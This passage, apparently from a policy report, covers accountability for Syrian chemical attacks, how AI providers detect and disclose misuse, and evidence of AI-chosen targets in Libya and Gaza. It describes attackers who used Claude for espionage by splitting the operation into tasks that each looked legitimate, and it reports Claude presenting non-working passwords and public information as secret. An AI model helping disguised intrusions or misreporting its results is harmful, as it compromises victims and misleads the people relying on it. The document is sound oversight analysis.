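A criminal conviction requires proof of what a particular person did, which takes much more evidence than blaming an air force. It also requires a defendant and a court with jurisdiction. The International Criminal Court (ICC) has no jurisdiction in Syria, and the OPCW cannot prosecute anyone, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syrians Lead Push to Create Global Chemical Weapons Tribunal* explains. A Security Council referral could have given the ICC jurisdiction, but Russia and China vetoed one in May 2014. In 2023 Syrian campaigners and lawyers proposed that states create a special court for chemical weapons by treaty.

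National courts in Europe have tried some Syrians under universal jurisdiction, the principle that a country may prosecute certain grave crimes wherever they took place. In November 2023, French judges issued arrest warrants for Assad and three others over the Ghouta attacks of August 2013, more than ten years earlier. France's highest court cancelled Assad's warrant in July 2025 because he had been a serving head of state, and therefore immune, when the judges issued it. The judges soon issued another because he was no longer in office. He lives in Russia, which has given him asylum.

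Prosecutions in Syria itself became possible only after Assad fled. In April 2026 the interior minister announced the arrest of Adnan Abboud Halawa, a former brigadier general whom he called one of the officers most responsible for the Ghouta chemical attack. On 13 October the foreign minister said that 18 suspects, including senior officers, were in custody and appearing before a specialised court over chemical attacks, according to UA.News' *Syria says 18 suspects detained over chemical attacks*.

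Syria's first big trial over Assad-era crimes is not an encouraging model. On 11 August 2026 a Damascus court sentenced Assad, his brother Maher and seven others to death over the repression that began in the city of Daraa in 2011. The case did not cover chemical weapons. The trial took nine sessions, and the Assad brothers were not in court. Just Security's *A Sentence in Damascus and An Accused in Moscow* objects that there is no sign the brothers received formal notice or had lawyers to contest the case. The court also relied almost entirely on witness testimony and did not immediately publish its reasons.

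Chemical weapons cases will face the same legal gaps. Syria's penal code does not define war crimes or crimes against humanity, and it does not clearly make commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes. Prosecutors could charge ordinary murder, but this works better against a helicopter crew than against a general who passed on an order. Some of the missing evidence may be in the archives the new government has opened.

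*Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use* (Abdulghany, 2026) argues that prosecutors should not charge a detainee with chemical weapons offences unless they can identify a specific incident and evidence. This is sound advice, because the OPCW's reports use a lower standard of proof than a criminal court and mostly identify military units.

Better procedure would take longer, but it would make convictions harder to overturn, as the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre points out. Syria could also join the ICC or accept its jurisdiction. The ICC does not impose the death penalty, so European governments would find it easier to press Russia to hand Assad over. The court could also investigate other parties to the war, including the new government's allies, which may be one reason for Damascus to hesitate.

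### Speed and error

| Response | Attack that prompted it | Date of response | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American strike | Khan Shaykhun, 4 April 2017 | 7 April 2017 | 3 days |
| American, British and French strikes | Douma, 7 April 2018 | 14 April 2018 | 7 days |
| American sanctions on 271 people | Khan Shaykhun | 24 April 2017 | 20 days |
| US-Russian disarmament plan | Ghouta, 21 August 2013 | 14 September 2013 | 24 days |
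| EU sanctions on 16 people | Khan Shaykhun | 17 July 2017 | 104 days |
| First American sanctions for chlorine attacks | Talmenes, 21 April 2014 | 12 January 2017 | 997 days |
| OPCW suspension | Ltamenah, 24 March 2017 | 21 April 2021 | 1,489 days |
| French arrest warrants | Ghouta | November 2023 | over 10 years |
| Arrest of Halawa in Syria | Ghouta | April 2026 | over 12 years |

The quickest responses came from single states and small groups of allies, as after the Salisbury poisoning. These governments could rely on their own intelligence, did not have to wait for inspectors to reach the site, and needed few other countries to agree. The disarmament plan was almost as quick, but only because the United States was threatening to act alone and Russia wanted to prevent that.

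Acting before an independent finding risks punishing the wrong party. In August 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, 13 days after attacks on two of its embassies in Africa. It said the factory was involved in making chemical weapons, a claim based largely on a soil sample its agents had collected. Roberts writes that the United States apparently failed to persuade its critics, and that this failure, like the yellow rain affair, made allies less willing to trust American evidence. He adds that some governments find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to support a penalty.

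In Syria, later investigations reached the same conclusion about who was responsible for the chemical attacks as the governments that had launched strikes in response, but the details of those governments' claims were less reliable. After Douma, the United States cited information pointing to sarin as well as chlorine, but the OPCW later found no nerve agent.

A government that acts alone also chooses which violations to punish. Only two of the roughly 300 attacks after Ghouta led to missile strikes, and both had killed dozens of people and produced shocking videos. Schneider and Lütkefend note that chlorine's low lethality made an attack less likely to reach the headlines, so Syrian commanders may have learned from selective enforcement how much they could do without being punished. The United States has also treated countries differently. It helped Iraq while Iraq was attacking Iran with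 gas, but punished Sudan in 2025 without publishing its evidence.

Waiting also has drawbacks. If the United States and its allies had waited for the OPCW to name a culprit at Douma, their response would have come almost five years after the attack. A reasonable compromise is to start with reversible measures, such as asset freezes and expulsions, and to require stronger evidence for measures that kill people.

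### How delay weakens a penalty

SIPRI argued in 1985 that verification is adequate if it detects militarily significant violations in time for an appropriate response. A simple calculation shows why time also matters for deterrence:

Expected cost = chance of attribution × penalty × yearly discount^delay

The discount factor measures how much a violator cares about the future. At 0.8, a penalty one year away counts for 80 per cent as much as the same penalty today. Suppose the chance of attribution is also 0.8 and the penalty is 100 points. With a one-year delay, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 100 × 0.8 = 64 points. With a nine-year delay, about as long as the OPCW took to attribute the Kafr Zeita attack, the expected penalty falls to 0.8 × 100 × 0.8^9, or about 11 points.

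If the violation is worth 30 points to the violator, the penalty deters it only when the delay is shorter than about four years and five months. Better attribution cannot make up for a long delay. Even if investigators were certain to identify the culprit, a penalty delayed by nine years would be worth only 13 points.

A government that may lose a war next year will discount the future more steeply. If each year of delay halves the weight it gives a penalty, the expected penalty falls to 40 points after one year and to less than a fifth of a point after nine. This may be why the prospect of a distant trial had so little visible effect on Assad's forces.

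The formula assumes that attribution always leads to a penalty, an assumption Iklé criticised. Multiplying by the chance of a response corrects this. If that chance is one in two, the 64 points become 32. The chance also depends on the attack. Syrian forces had good reason to prefer chlorine, because a sarin attack that killed hundreds was likely to bring a military response and a chlorine attack that killed nobody was not.

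Mistaken accusations also weaken deterrence, because a government has less reason to obey a rule if it expects punishment anyway. Suppose accusers who act at once blame a guilty government 80 per cent of the time and an innocent one 20 per cent of the time. Breaking the rule then raises the expected punishment by only 60 points (80 − 20). Suppose slower investigators also blame a guilty government 80 per cent of the time but an innocent one only 2 per cent of the time, and each year of delay reduces the deterrent effect by a fifth. If they take a year, breaking the rule adds about 62 points ((80 − 2) × 0.8), slightly more than when accusers act at once. If they take two years, it adds only about 50.

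With these numbers, waiting for the investigators is worthwhile if they finish within about 14 months. The Joint Investigative Mechanism took less than seven months to attribute the Khan Shaykhun attack, but the OPCW team that took over its work has finished each of its cases at least three years after the attack.

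## How misuse of commercial AI models is detected and disclosed

Inspectors from the OPCW need a government's consent to visit the site of an attack, and may wait years for evidence. By contrast, every request to a commercial AI model passes through the computers of the company that runs it, so the company may hold a record of misuse before anyone outside suspects it, and can block the user the same day. In most cases the company also decides whether to tell the victims, the police or the public.

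### What a provider can see

Providers know the details a customer gave when opening an account, such as an email address and payment information, and the internet addresses the customer connects from. They can examine the customer's requests (prompts) and the model's replies (outputs), although some business contracts limit how long providers can keep them. They also see patterns of use, such as how fast requests arrive and whether several accounts are working on the same task.

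Providers handle too many conversations for people to read them all, so they use classifiers, programs that score conversations for signs of prohibited use. A classifier can seldom settle a case alone, because misuse is rare. If 100 of a day's 10 million conversations belong to an attack, and a classifier flags 90 per cent of those and 0.1 per cent of the innocent ones, it produces 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one flagged conversation in 100 then involves an attack. Requiring a second, independent signal with the same error rates would leave 81 attack conversations and about 10 innocent ones. Real signals are seldom independent, however, because an honest security tester looks suspicious in several ways at once, so it is mostly people who have to distinguish testers from criminals.

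Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, outlines in *Threat Intelligence* how its investigators handle misuse. They take leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. They work out what the user was doing, identify the user "where the evidence allows", ban the accounts and share what they have learned "when relevant". Anthropic used automated safeguards and human investigations to find 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

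People sometimes misuse AI models through accounts that belong to someone else. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole API keys, the passwords a customer's software uses to call a model. One gang used a victim's key for about three weeks. A lone activist who attacked European political organisations used only stolen keys for a month. The provider's records then identify an innocent customer as the user. Unauthorised resellers cause a similar problem, because one account may carry requests from many strangers.

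Resale can also send users' requests to a company they never meant to deal with. Anthropic alleges that two Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own. According to *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026), the material that reached Claude this way included surveillance footage from a user probably affiliated with the Chinese military.

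DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so the company can monitor requests to its own online service but not to downloaded copies.

TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools* reports that ARTEX, a program that uses AI models to look for weaknesses in computer networks, came out in July 2026. Its Chinese developer meant it for authorised security testing, but criminals and spies soon adopted it. ARTEX has no model of its own, so users connect it to one. The FBI found that attacker-controlled installations mostly used Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's, which were cheap and capable and had no visible safeguards against this use, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). The developer withdrew the program on 8 October, but copies kept circulating.

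Without a provider's records, others have to look for attackers from the outside. Amazon ran decoy systems that recorded ARTEX activity between 3 October and 5 November. The security firm Censys found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Another firm, Infrawatch, counted 10,848 services running ARTEX or similar programs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. These counts probably include installations run by honest testers, and they miss any that are properly hidden.

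### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. The operators had disguised their purpose, and each task looked legitimate by itself, but they kept going long enough to trigger detection. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinating with authorities.

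The operators targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results.

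Anthropic published its account on 13 November, about 59 days after it detected the campaign and 49 days after the investigation ended. It did not say which countries' authorities it had contacted or how many of the 30 organisations it had warned.

It also gave no start date. The time between the first intrusion and its detection mattered most for the victims, because their data was exposed throughout. That interval was 466 days in the SolarWinds case and could have been days or months in the Claude case.

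In its report, Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, but did not give its grounds. The report also contained no technical indicators, such as the internet addresses the attackers had used, that other organisations could have used to search their own records for the same intruders. Security researchers soon complained about both omissions. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, which had put peak activity at thousands of requests per second instead of thousands of requests, often several per second.

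Some of the argument was about motives. On the day Anthropic published its report, Senator Chris Murphy wrote that AI would "destroy us" without swift regulation (Newsmax, *Foreign Spies Deploying AI in Cyberattacks*, 2025). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was being played by people who wanted to regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic competes with open models, and its report argues that Claude's abilities make it crucial for cyber defence. But a company gains little from announcing that its product was used to break into government agencies.

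Anthropic's description of what Claude did deserves more trust than its claim about who was responsible, because it could read the requests and Claude's replies. A provider's records may show working hours, language and choice of targets, but these are indirect signs of a state's involvement, and a careful intruder can fake some of them. Anthropic may have had better evidence from its intelligence partners. It could have let an independent laboratory or another government examine that evidence and publish a conclusion, much as Britain asked the OPCW to check its identification of the Salisbury nerve agent.

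### Anthropic's and Google's findings in 2026

Anthropic published its next large set of cases on 10 September 2026, covering activity it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The delay from disruption to publication was therefore between about 10 and 283 days. Holding cases for a periodic report can delay public disclosure by months, even if the provider warned the victims at once.

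This time Anthropic published technical indicators for several cases, which addresses part of the earlier criticism, and gave better grounds for some of its attributions. One group had targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including government ministries and drone manufacturers. Anthropic linked it to Russian state espionage because one operator spoke Russian, the targets matched Russian interests, and the evidence agreed with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, the group that Western governments blame for the SolarWinds breach. Microsoft had independently described part of the operation in July, two months before Anthropic.

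A second group had targeted about 50 organisations and probably worked from Changsha, in China. Anthropic identified two of its members as computer science undergraduates, one of whom was applying for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. These details do not establish whether a state directed the group. It collected material of interest to Chinese intelligence, but its hands-on intrusions were all against targets inside China.

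The students also illustrate a new difficulty for attribution. Investigators used to treat a large, skilful operation as a sign that a state was behind it, because few others had the staff. Anthropic no longer considers skill a reliable sign, since an activist, scattered criminals and a state espionage operator have each run campaigns against many victims with Claude's help.

Google reported a similar change. ICAEW, a British accountancy body, noted in November 2025 that Google had found existing AI attack tools not very successful and still at a testing stage. A year later, Google reported that attackers were increasingly using AI to turn newly repaired software flaws into attacks without human intervention, according to The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026). That finding describes a trend across many attackers, so it has no start or detection date to compare with Anthropic's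 cases.

Doubts about the evidence remain. After the September report, The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that the media uncritically repeated claims by Anthropic that nobody could verify. The complaint is fair for cases known only from Anthropic's logs, but Microsoft had published its own findings on the Russian case.

### How governments recognised the attacks of autumn 2026

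The FBI says attackers were using ARTEX by August 2026, within about a month of its release. The bureau warned organisations on 13 November, 74 to 104 days after the first known attacks. By then attackers had stolen personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. They had also compromised customers of a cloud backup service, which gave them access to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts.

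The European Commission detected an attack on its own systems on 22 October and confirmed it four days later. For several days, staff had no access to software for pay, leave and medical claims. The Commission's highest internal crisis body met urgently in early November, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems*. The public learned of the attack only on 19 November, 28 days after detection, when Politico reported it and a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed it at the midday press briefing.

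When journalists asked why the Commission had kept quiet, Regnier answered that countermeasures have to stay out of public view to be effective, and that there had been "no hiding whatsoever" (Help Net Security, *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems*, 2026). The need for effective countermeasures is a good reason to keep them secret but a weaker one to withhold news of the attack itself. He confirmed the attack on the 19th while giving few details of the countermeasures beyond the temporary shutdown of several applications.

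Other EU institutions got an earlier warning from CERT-EU, their shared cybersecurity service. On 5 November, two weeks before the public learned who one of the victims was, CERT-EU reported AI-driven activity against the bodies it protects and said that the activity very probably involved ARTEX.

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. This counts as recognition of the wider problem, 55 to 84 days after the rise began. The centre found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster, more persistently and at lower cost. Its annual review, published three weeks earlier, had already warned that attackers were using AI to work faster and at greater scale. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, the centre also expected states to be able to use AI in cyber operations by 2028. If that summary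 is accurate, the forecast was oddly late, since Anthropic had described such an operation a year before.

On 27 November Britain's welfare department announced that some of its online services were disrupted. Three days later Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled a cyberattack on the department. International Business Times UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that this was an assessment, not a completed forensic finding. The government had not identified the tools, and investigators were still checking whether anyone had taken data.

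Canada made its disclosure on 30 November, the same day as Burnham. Five days earlier, on 25 November, its foreign ministry had discovered that intruders had breached the system through which companies apply for export permits, including permits for military goods. The government took the system down and restored it on 28 November. But it had been detecting unauthorised activity in its networks for several weeks before the announcement. On 29 September, its cyber agency had responded to reports of suspected AI activity against public government websites by saying it saw no sign that government systems were compromised, according to Infokava's *AI-enabled hackers hit Canada's government networks, breaching export permit system*.

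The first Canadian statements did not say whether anyone had stolen information. Prime Minister Mark Carney said the next day that the attack had compromised "some data", while his defence minister could not say whether this included personal information, as CityNews' *Carney says threat of AI-powered cyberattacks will only increase* (2026) reports. The Canadian public heard sooner than the European public did, but with less certainty, which is often a drawback of early disclosure.

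| Case | Start | Detection | Public disclosure | Detection to disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude campaign attributed to China | not given | mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | about 59 days |
| Claude campaign linked to Russia | not given | not given | 10 September 2026 | unknown |
| Claude campaign from Changsha | not given | not given | 10 September 2026 | unknown |
| European Commission | not given | 22 October 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 28 days |
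| British welfare department | not given | not given | 27–30 November 2026 | unknown |
| Canadian export permits | not given | 25 November 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 5 days |

None of the six disclosures included a start date. Investigators may not yet have known it, since three of the cases were still under investigation in early December. A start date would also show how long the defences had failed, which governments and companies are reluctant to publicise.

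AI-assisted attacks may be easier to notice than older ones. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), an article on defending against AI attack programs, these programs currently give up stealth for speed. The SolarWinds intruders moved quietly for more than a year, whereas an AI program that tries thousands of things in an hour leaves many traces. But defenders can have little time to act on those traces, as some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access, meaning control over important parts of a network, in under three hours. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems points out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a system offline still takes an hour.

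Rapid detection therefore does not guarantee a timely response. Disclosure after five days is fast for this field, but it can only help later victims.

### Whether anyone named a state

By early December, the European Commission, Britain and Canada had neither named a culprit nor announced a penalty. The US cyber agency, CISA, said on 30 November that it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. It did not give the number, identify the agencies or blame any country, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*.

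The New York Times reported on 4 December that officials were privately increasingly confident that hackers affiliated with China had broken into an unclassified CIA system, an FBI crime database and the Agriculture Department. No agency had confirmed this publicly, and China's embassy dismissed the accusation as disinformation, according to Sambad English's *China-linked hackers suspected of breaching CIA, FBI systems using AI tool*. The next day, the FBI issued another warning, describing campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. The suspected Chinese role remained unconfirmed.

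CrowdStrike reported in October that a China-linked group had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents. On 25 November, Microsoft named Salt Typhoon among ARTEX's users. The US government had already blamed that group for breaking into American telephone networks. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* points out that these findings do not establish that the same groups broke into the American agencies.

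ARTEX is poor evidence of who used it. A Chinese engineer wrote it, and most attackers ran it with Chinese models, but anyone could download both. Microsoft found state-sponsored and criminal groups from more than one country using ARTEX. Investigators need other evidence, such as servers or passwords that a group has used before, and a few weeks is not long to collect it. The United States formally attributed the SolarWinds attack 123 days after its discovery. By 5 December, only 44 days had passed since the Commission detected the attack against it.

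Politics may also have played a part. Shortly before meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, in November, President Donald Trump said in an interview, "We spy on China; they spy on us." A government that regards an intrusion as ordinary spying has little reason to punish it. In October, however, the United States and several allies identified Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese security firm, as a supporter of hacking campaigns, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* (2026). That advisory did not concern the AI-assisted attacks.

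American agencies also named Chinese AI companies over a different kind of misuse. On 8 September the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI warned that Chinese developers were collecting American models' answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. In a report two days later, Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of doing this since February. It said operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and sent Claude nearly 3 million requests on the busiest day. The provider and the government disclosed their findings in the same week, perhaps because they shared a commercial and strategic interest in doing so.

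Most responses to the autumn attacks concerned defence and future rules. Burnham ordered a review of cyber defences across government and promised to seek an international agreement on AI safeguards during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. Carney supported the idea. The United States had a more forceful option. Trump had announced in August that law enforcement agencies could work with private firms on offensive cyber operations against foreign attackers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2030 Sets Out ‘Aggressive, Anticipatory’ Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). Such an operation could be very fast, but it would carry the same risk of hitting the wrong party as the 1998 missile strike on Sudan's pharmaceutical factory.

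### Who must be told

OpenAI's handling of a breach in 2023 shows how little a company once had to report. Early that year, a hacker broke into its internal messaging system and stole details of its technology from employees' discussions. Executives told staff and the board in April. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Nobody outside the company had a chance to check whether they were right about him. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, about 15 months after the executives told staff.

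The European Union, California and New York have since created reporting duties for developers of the most capable models.

| Jurisdiction | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
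| California | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

The EU's AI Act only requires companies to report an incident "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, sets deadlines in days, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. California's deadlines start when the incident is discovered, and New York's start when the company determines that one has occurred. A company that investigates slowly can therefore report later without missing a deadline.

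The Claude campaign of 2025 would probably not have triggered most of these duties. Anthropic finished its investigation in ten days, so it could easily have met California's 15-day limit. But the state's law, SB 53, covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The campaign, with about 30 espionage targets and a handful of successful intrusions, was far below that level. The law also covers the theft of a model's parameters, but only if someone is killed or hurt as a result. Under the EU rules, a duty to report would depend on whether the intrusions had seriously harmed property or essential services, which espionage usually does not aim to do.

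OpenAI's 2023 breach would not have met California's test either, because the hacker did not reach the models and nobody was hurt. The EU code's wording on cybersecurity breaches is broader and might have covered it, depending on how serious the company judged the theft to be. Outsiders could not check that judgement in 2023.

These laws are aimed at disasters and do not cover the kind of case that has occurred, in which a foreign government may have used a commercial model to spy on organisations in several countries. Disclosure of such cases still depends on the provider.

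Victims have separate reporting duties. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, operators of essential services must send an early warning of a significant incident to their national authority or cyber response team within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. If the incident affects other member states, the authorities must inform them. The Commission follows similar rules and reports to CERT-EU. It also notified the European Data Protection Supervisor of an AI-driven attack on its systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026). All of these reports can reach the right officials without becoming public.

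Very little information would automatically reach a country outside the EU. California may pass a report to the federal government but does not have to send it abroad. It keeps individual reports out of public records and will publish only anonymous yearly summaries. If an American provider found that someone had used its model against a ministry in Kenya or Brazil, none of the three sets of AI rules would require anyone to tell that ministry. The provider might tell the ministry anyway, as Anthropic says it did "as appropriate" in 2025.

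Nuclear accidents are subject to a stricter rule. After the Soviet Union was slow to admit the Chernobyl disaster, governments agreed in 1986 that a state must promptly notify other states, directly or through the IAEA, of any accident whose radiation may affect them. A comparable rule for AI would need to specify who decides that misuse has probably occurred, since a provider's first flag is usually wrong. It could require a short private notice to each victim's government once human investigators confirm an intrusion. The public report and any attribution could follow.

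A government can also act on the provider directly. In June 2026 the United States ordered restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's models. It could act quickly because Anthropic is American and controls its own service, so the order needed no international finding or vote abroad. Such a measure affects honest foreign customers as well as spies. Its effectiveness also depends on how well the provider can identify its users, since a foreign attacker using a key stolen from an American customer looks like that customer. An order to Anthropic also has no effect on the downloaded Chinese models that attackers could run with ARTEX a few months later.

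## Evidence of unlawful AI use in weapons

Anthropic could search its own records for AI-assisted intrusions by its customers, but an army that puts AI in a drone usually runs the software itself and keeps any records. Outsiders have the wreckage, the victims and perhaps a video, and these may not show whether a person or the software chose the target.

### What the wreck of a drone can prove

Physical sampling can come close to proving a chemical violation, because sarin has no lawful use in war. But finding AI in a weapon proves very little, because AI has many lawful military uses. Investigators therefore have to reconstruct the decision to attack: what the sensors detected, how the software classified it, and whether anyone approved the attack.

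Some drones can attack either under manual control or on their own. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case in the Red Cross's online casebook, reprints an article on one of them, the Turkish Kargu-2. In the article, the researcher Zachary Kallenborn points out that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". The airframe, camera and explosive are the same, and the explosion may destroy the memory. A computer recovered from the wreck could show that the software was able to choose targets, but it would also need to hold a record of the flight to show that the software chose this one.

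The best evidence would be a log of the sensor images, the operator's commands and the software version. That log normally belongs to the force under investigation, which may have deleted it or never kept one. Unlike the sarin in a survivor's blood, the software on all the force's drones can also be updated before inspectors arrive, and they would then be testing a different program from the one used in the attack.

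### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Libya's UN-backed government began an offensive against a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar, on 27 March 2020 and had driven his troops from the outskirts of Tripoli by early June. Turkey was arming the government's forces in breach of a UN embargo. The weapons it sent included the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor drone that dives onto its target and explodes.

The *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (8 March 2021), by the UN experts who monitored the embargo, states that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. It adds that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

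The report gives no date or place for any Kargu-2 attack and does not say that one killed anyone. The "or" leaves it unclear which weapons hit which targets. The sentence about connectivity describes the drones' setup but does not make clear whether a person had already picked the target before the drone stopped needing the link.

The evidence behind these sentences is also thin. For this part of the report, the panel listed confidential military sources, UN reporting, two published analyses, its own analysis and social media commentary. Its annex on the Kargu-2 is a single infographic. The panel had little reason to investigate further, because its job was to find breaches of the embargo, which only required showing that the drone had come from Turkey. It recorded the transfer as identified on 27 May 2020, 285 days before the report's date.

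The press noticed the passage almost three months later, and some details changed. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* added "without being instructed to" in its headline. bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’* (2021) stated in its text that the UN had not determined whether the drone killed anyone. It also placed the event in a skirmish in March 2020, which seems to be when the offensive was announced. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* described a strike on one column, although the panel had made only a general remark about convoys and retreating troops.

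In an article for The Verge, which Rešlová reprints, James Vincent rightly warned that the UN had not said autonomous drones killed people. But he misapplied the UN report's words when he wrote that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones. In the report, those words refer to Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems.

Turkey and the manufacturer, STM, denied the story. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an operator has to press a button, according to The EurAsian Times. The Turkish official İsmail Demir said that his country's procedure for giving the final order was unambiguous (TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*). Both men had an interest in saying so, and STM's own marketing had advertised machine learning that could respond to a "vehicle, person etc.". But advertising is also poor evidence, because companies write it to persuade buyers.

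Kallenborn thought the UN report "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". McDonald's view is better supported, because an autonomous attack in Libya is plausible but nobody has published evidence that one took place.

It would not necessarily have been illegal either. Retreating soldiers are normally lawful targets unless they are surrendering, wounded or otherwise out of the fight. To find a violation, investigators would have needed to know who was in the convoys and what those people were doing when the drones struck.

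### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

Israel's use of AI in Gaza was partly known. Its military described the fighting there in May 2021 as an "AI war", according to The Conversation. The public did not know how much officers relied on the software.

Two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, described the Israeli army's targeting systems, citing anonymous intelligence sources. In late 2023 they reported on the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which suggests buildings to bomb. Four months later, on 3 April 2024, they disclosed Lavender, which marks people as targets, according to Common Dreams. A third program, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the army when a marked man had gone home, often to his family.

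According to the excerpt in Longreads (2024), Lavender marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects. Early in the war, which began on 7 October 2023, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. One source said he spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. Fortune (2024) noted that the army had previously assassinated only people whom it had thoroughly assessed and found to be senior operatives.

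The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) replied the same day in a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of people approved for attack. The Washington Times (2024) quoted the army's website, which said the aim was a "complete match" between the AI's recommendation and the identification made by a person. The newspaper also cautioned that the journalist, Yuval Abraham, was not impartial, since an Israeli strike had hit a close friend's home.

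The two accounts agree that software combines intelligence about people and that a human being approves the strike. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds that the IDF does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. The dispute is mainly about how carefully officers checked the targets, and the army's records could probably settle it. If approvals typically took 20 seconds and officers hardly ever rejected a name, the journalists' sources were right, whereas long reviews and frequent rejections would support the army.

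Outsiders have not seen those records. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully judge the reports unless the IDF gives access to its systems.

The main UN inquiry has had no more success getting information from Israel. *The essence of childhood has been destroyed* (2026), the UN Commission of Inquiry's paper on the killing and mistreatment of Palestinian children, records that Israel answered none of the 13 requests for information or access that the commission sent after October 2023. The commission still found reasonable grounds to believe that named army units may be responsible for particular killings and injuries, and it linked the Kfir Brigade to drone strikes that killed two brothers, aged nine and ten, on 29 November 2025. Israel's foreign ministry called the report a "libelous sham" and its claims unverified, according to the Los Angeles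 Times' *Independent U.N.-commissioned experts accuse Israel of targeting Gaza children, repeat genocide claim* (2026).

The commission's main conclusions are about units, weapons and intent, and do not depend on whether software suggested a target. No official inquiry appears to have examined Lavender's records or established how the system affected any particular strike.

| Step | Kargu-2 in Libya | Lavender in Gaza |
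| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged use | Spring 2020; UN panel identified the drone on 27 May | Early in the war that began on 7 October 2023 |
| Public disclosure | 8 March 2021 | 3 April 2024 |
| Interval | 285 days from identification | At most 179 days from the start of the war |
| Official finding on the role of AI | None known | None known |

Journalists disclosed Lavender faster because people who had used it were willing to talk. These witnesses can describe things that would not be in a machine's log, such as a commander pressing them to hurry. But readers cannot question anonymous witnesses or tell how typical their experience was.

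### The law now, and the Geneva decision

*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) explains that international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, already applies to these weapons. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. States that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, must also review the legality of new weapons, but they need not publish the results.

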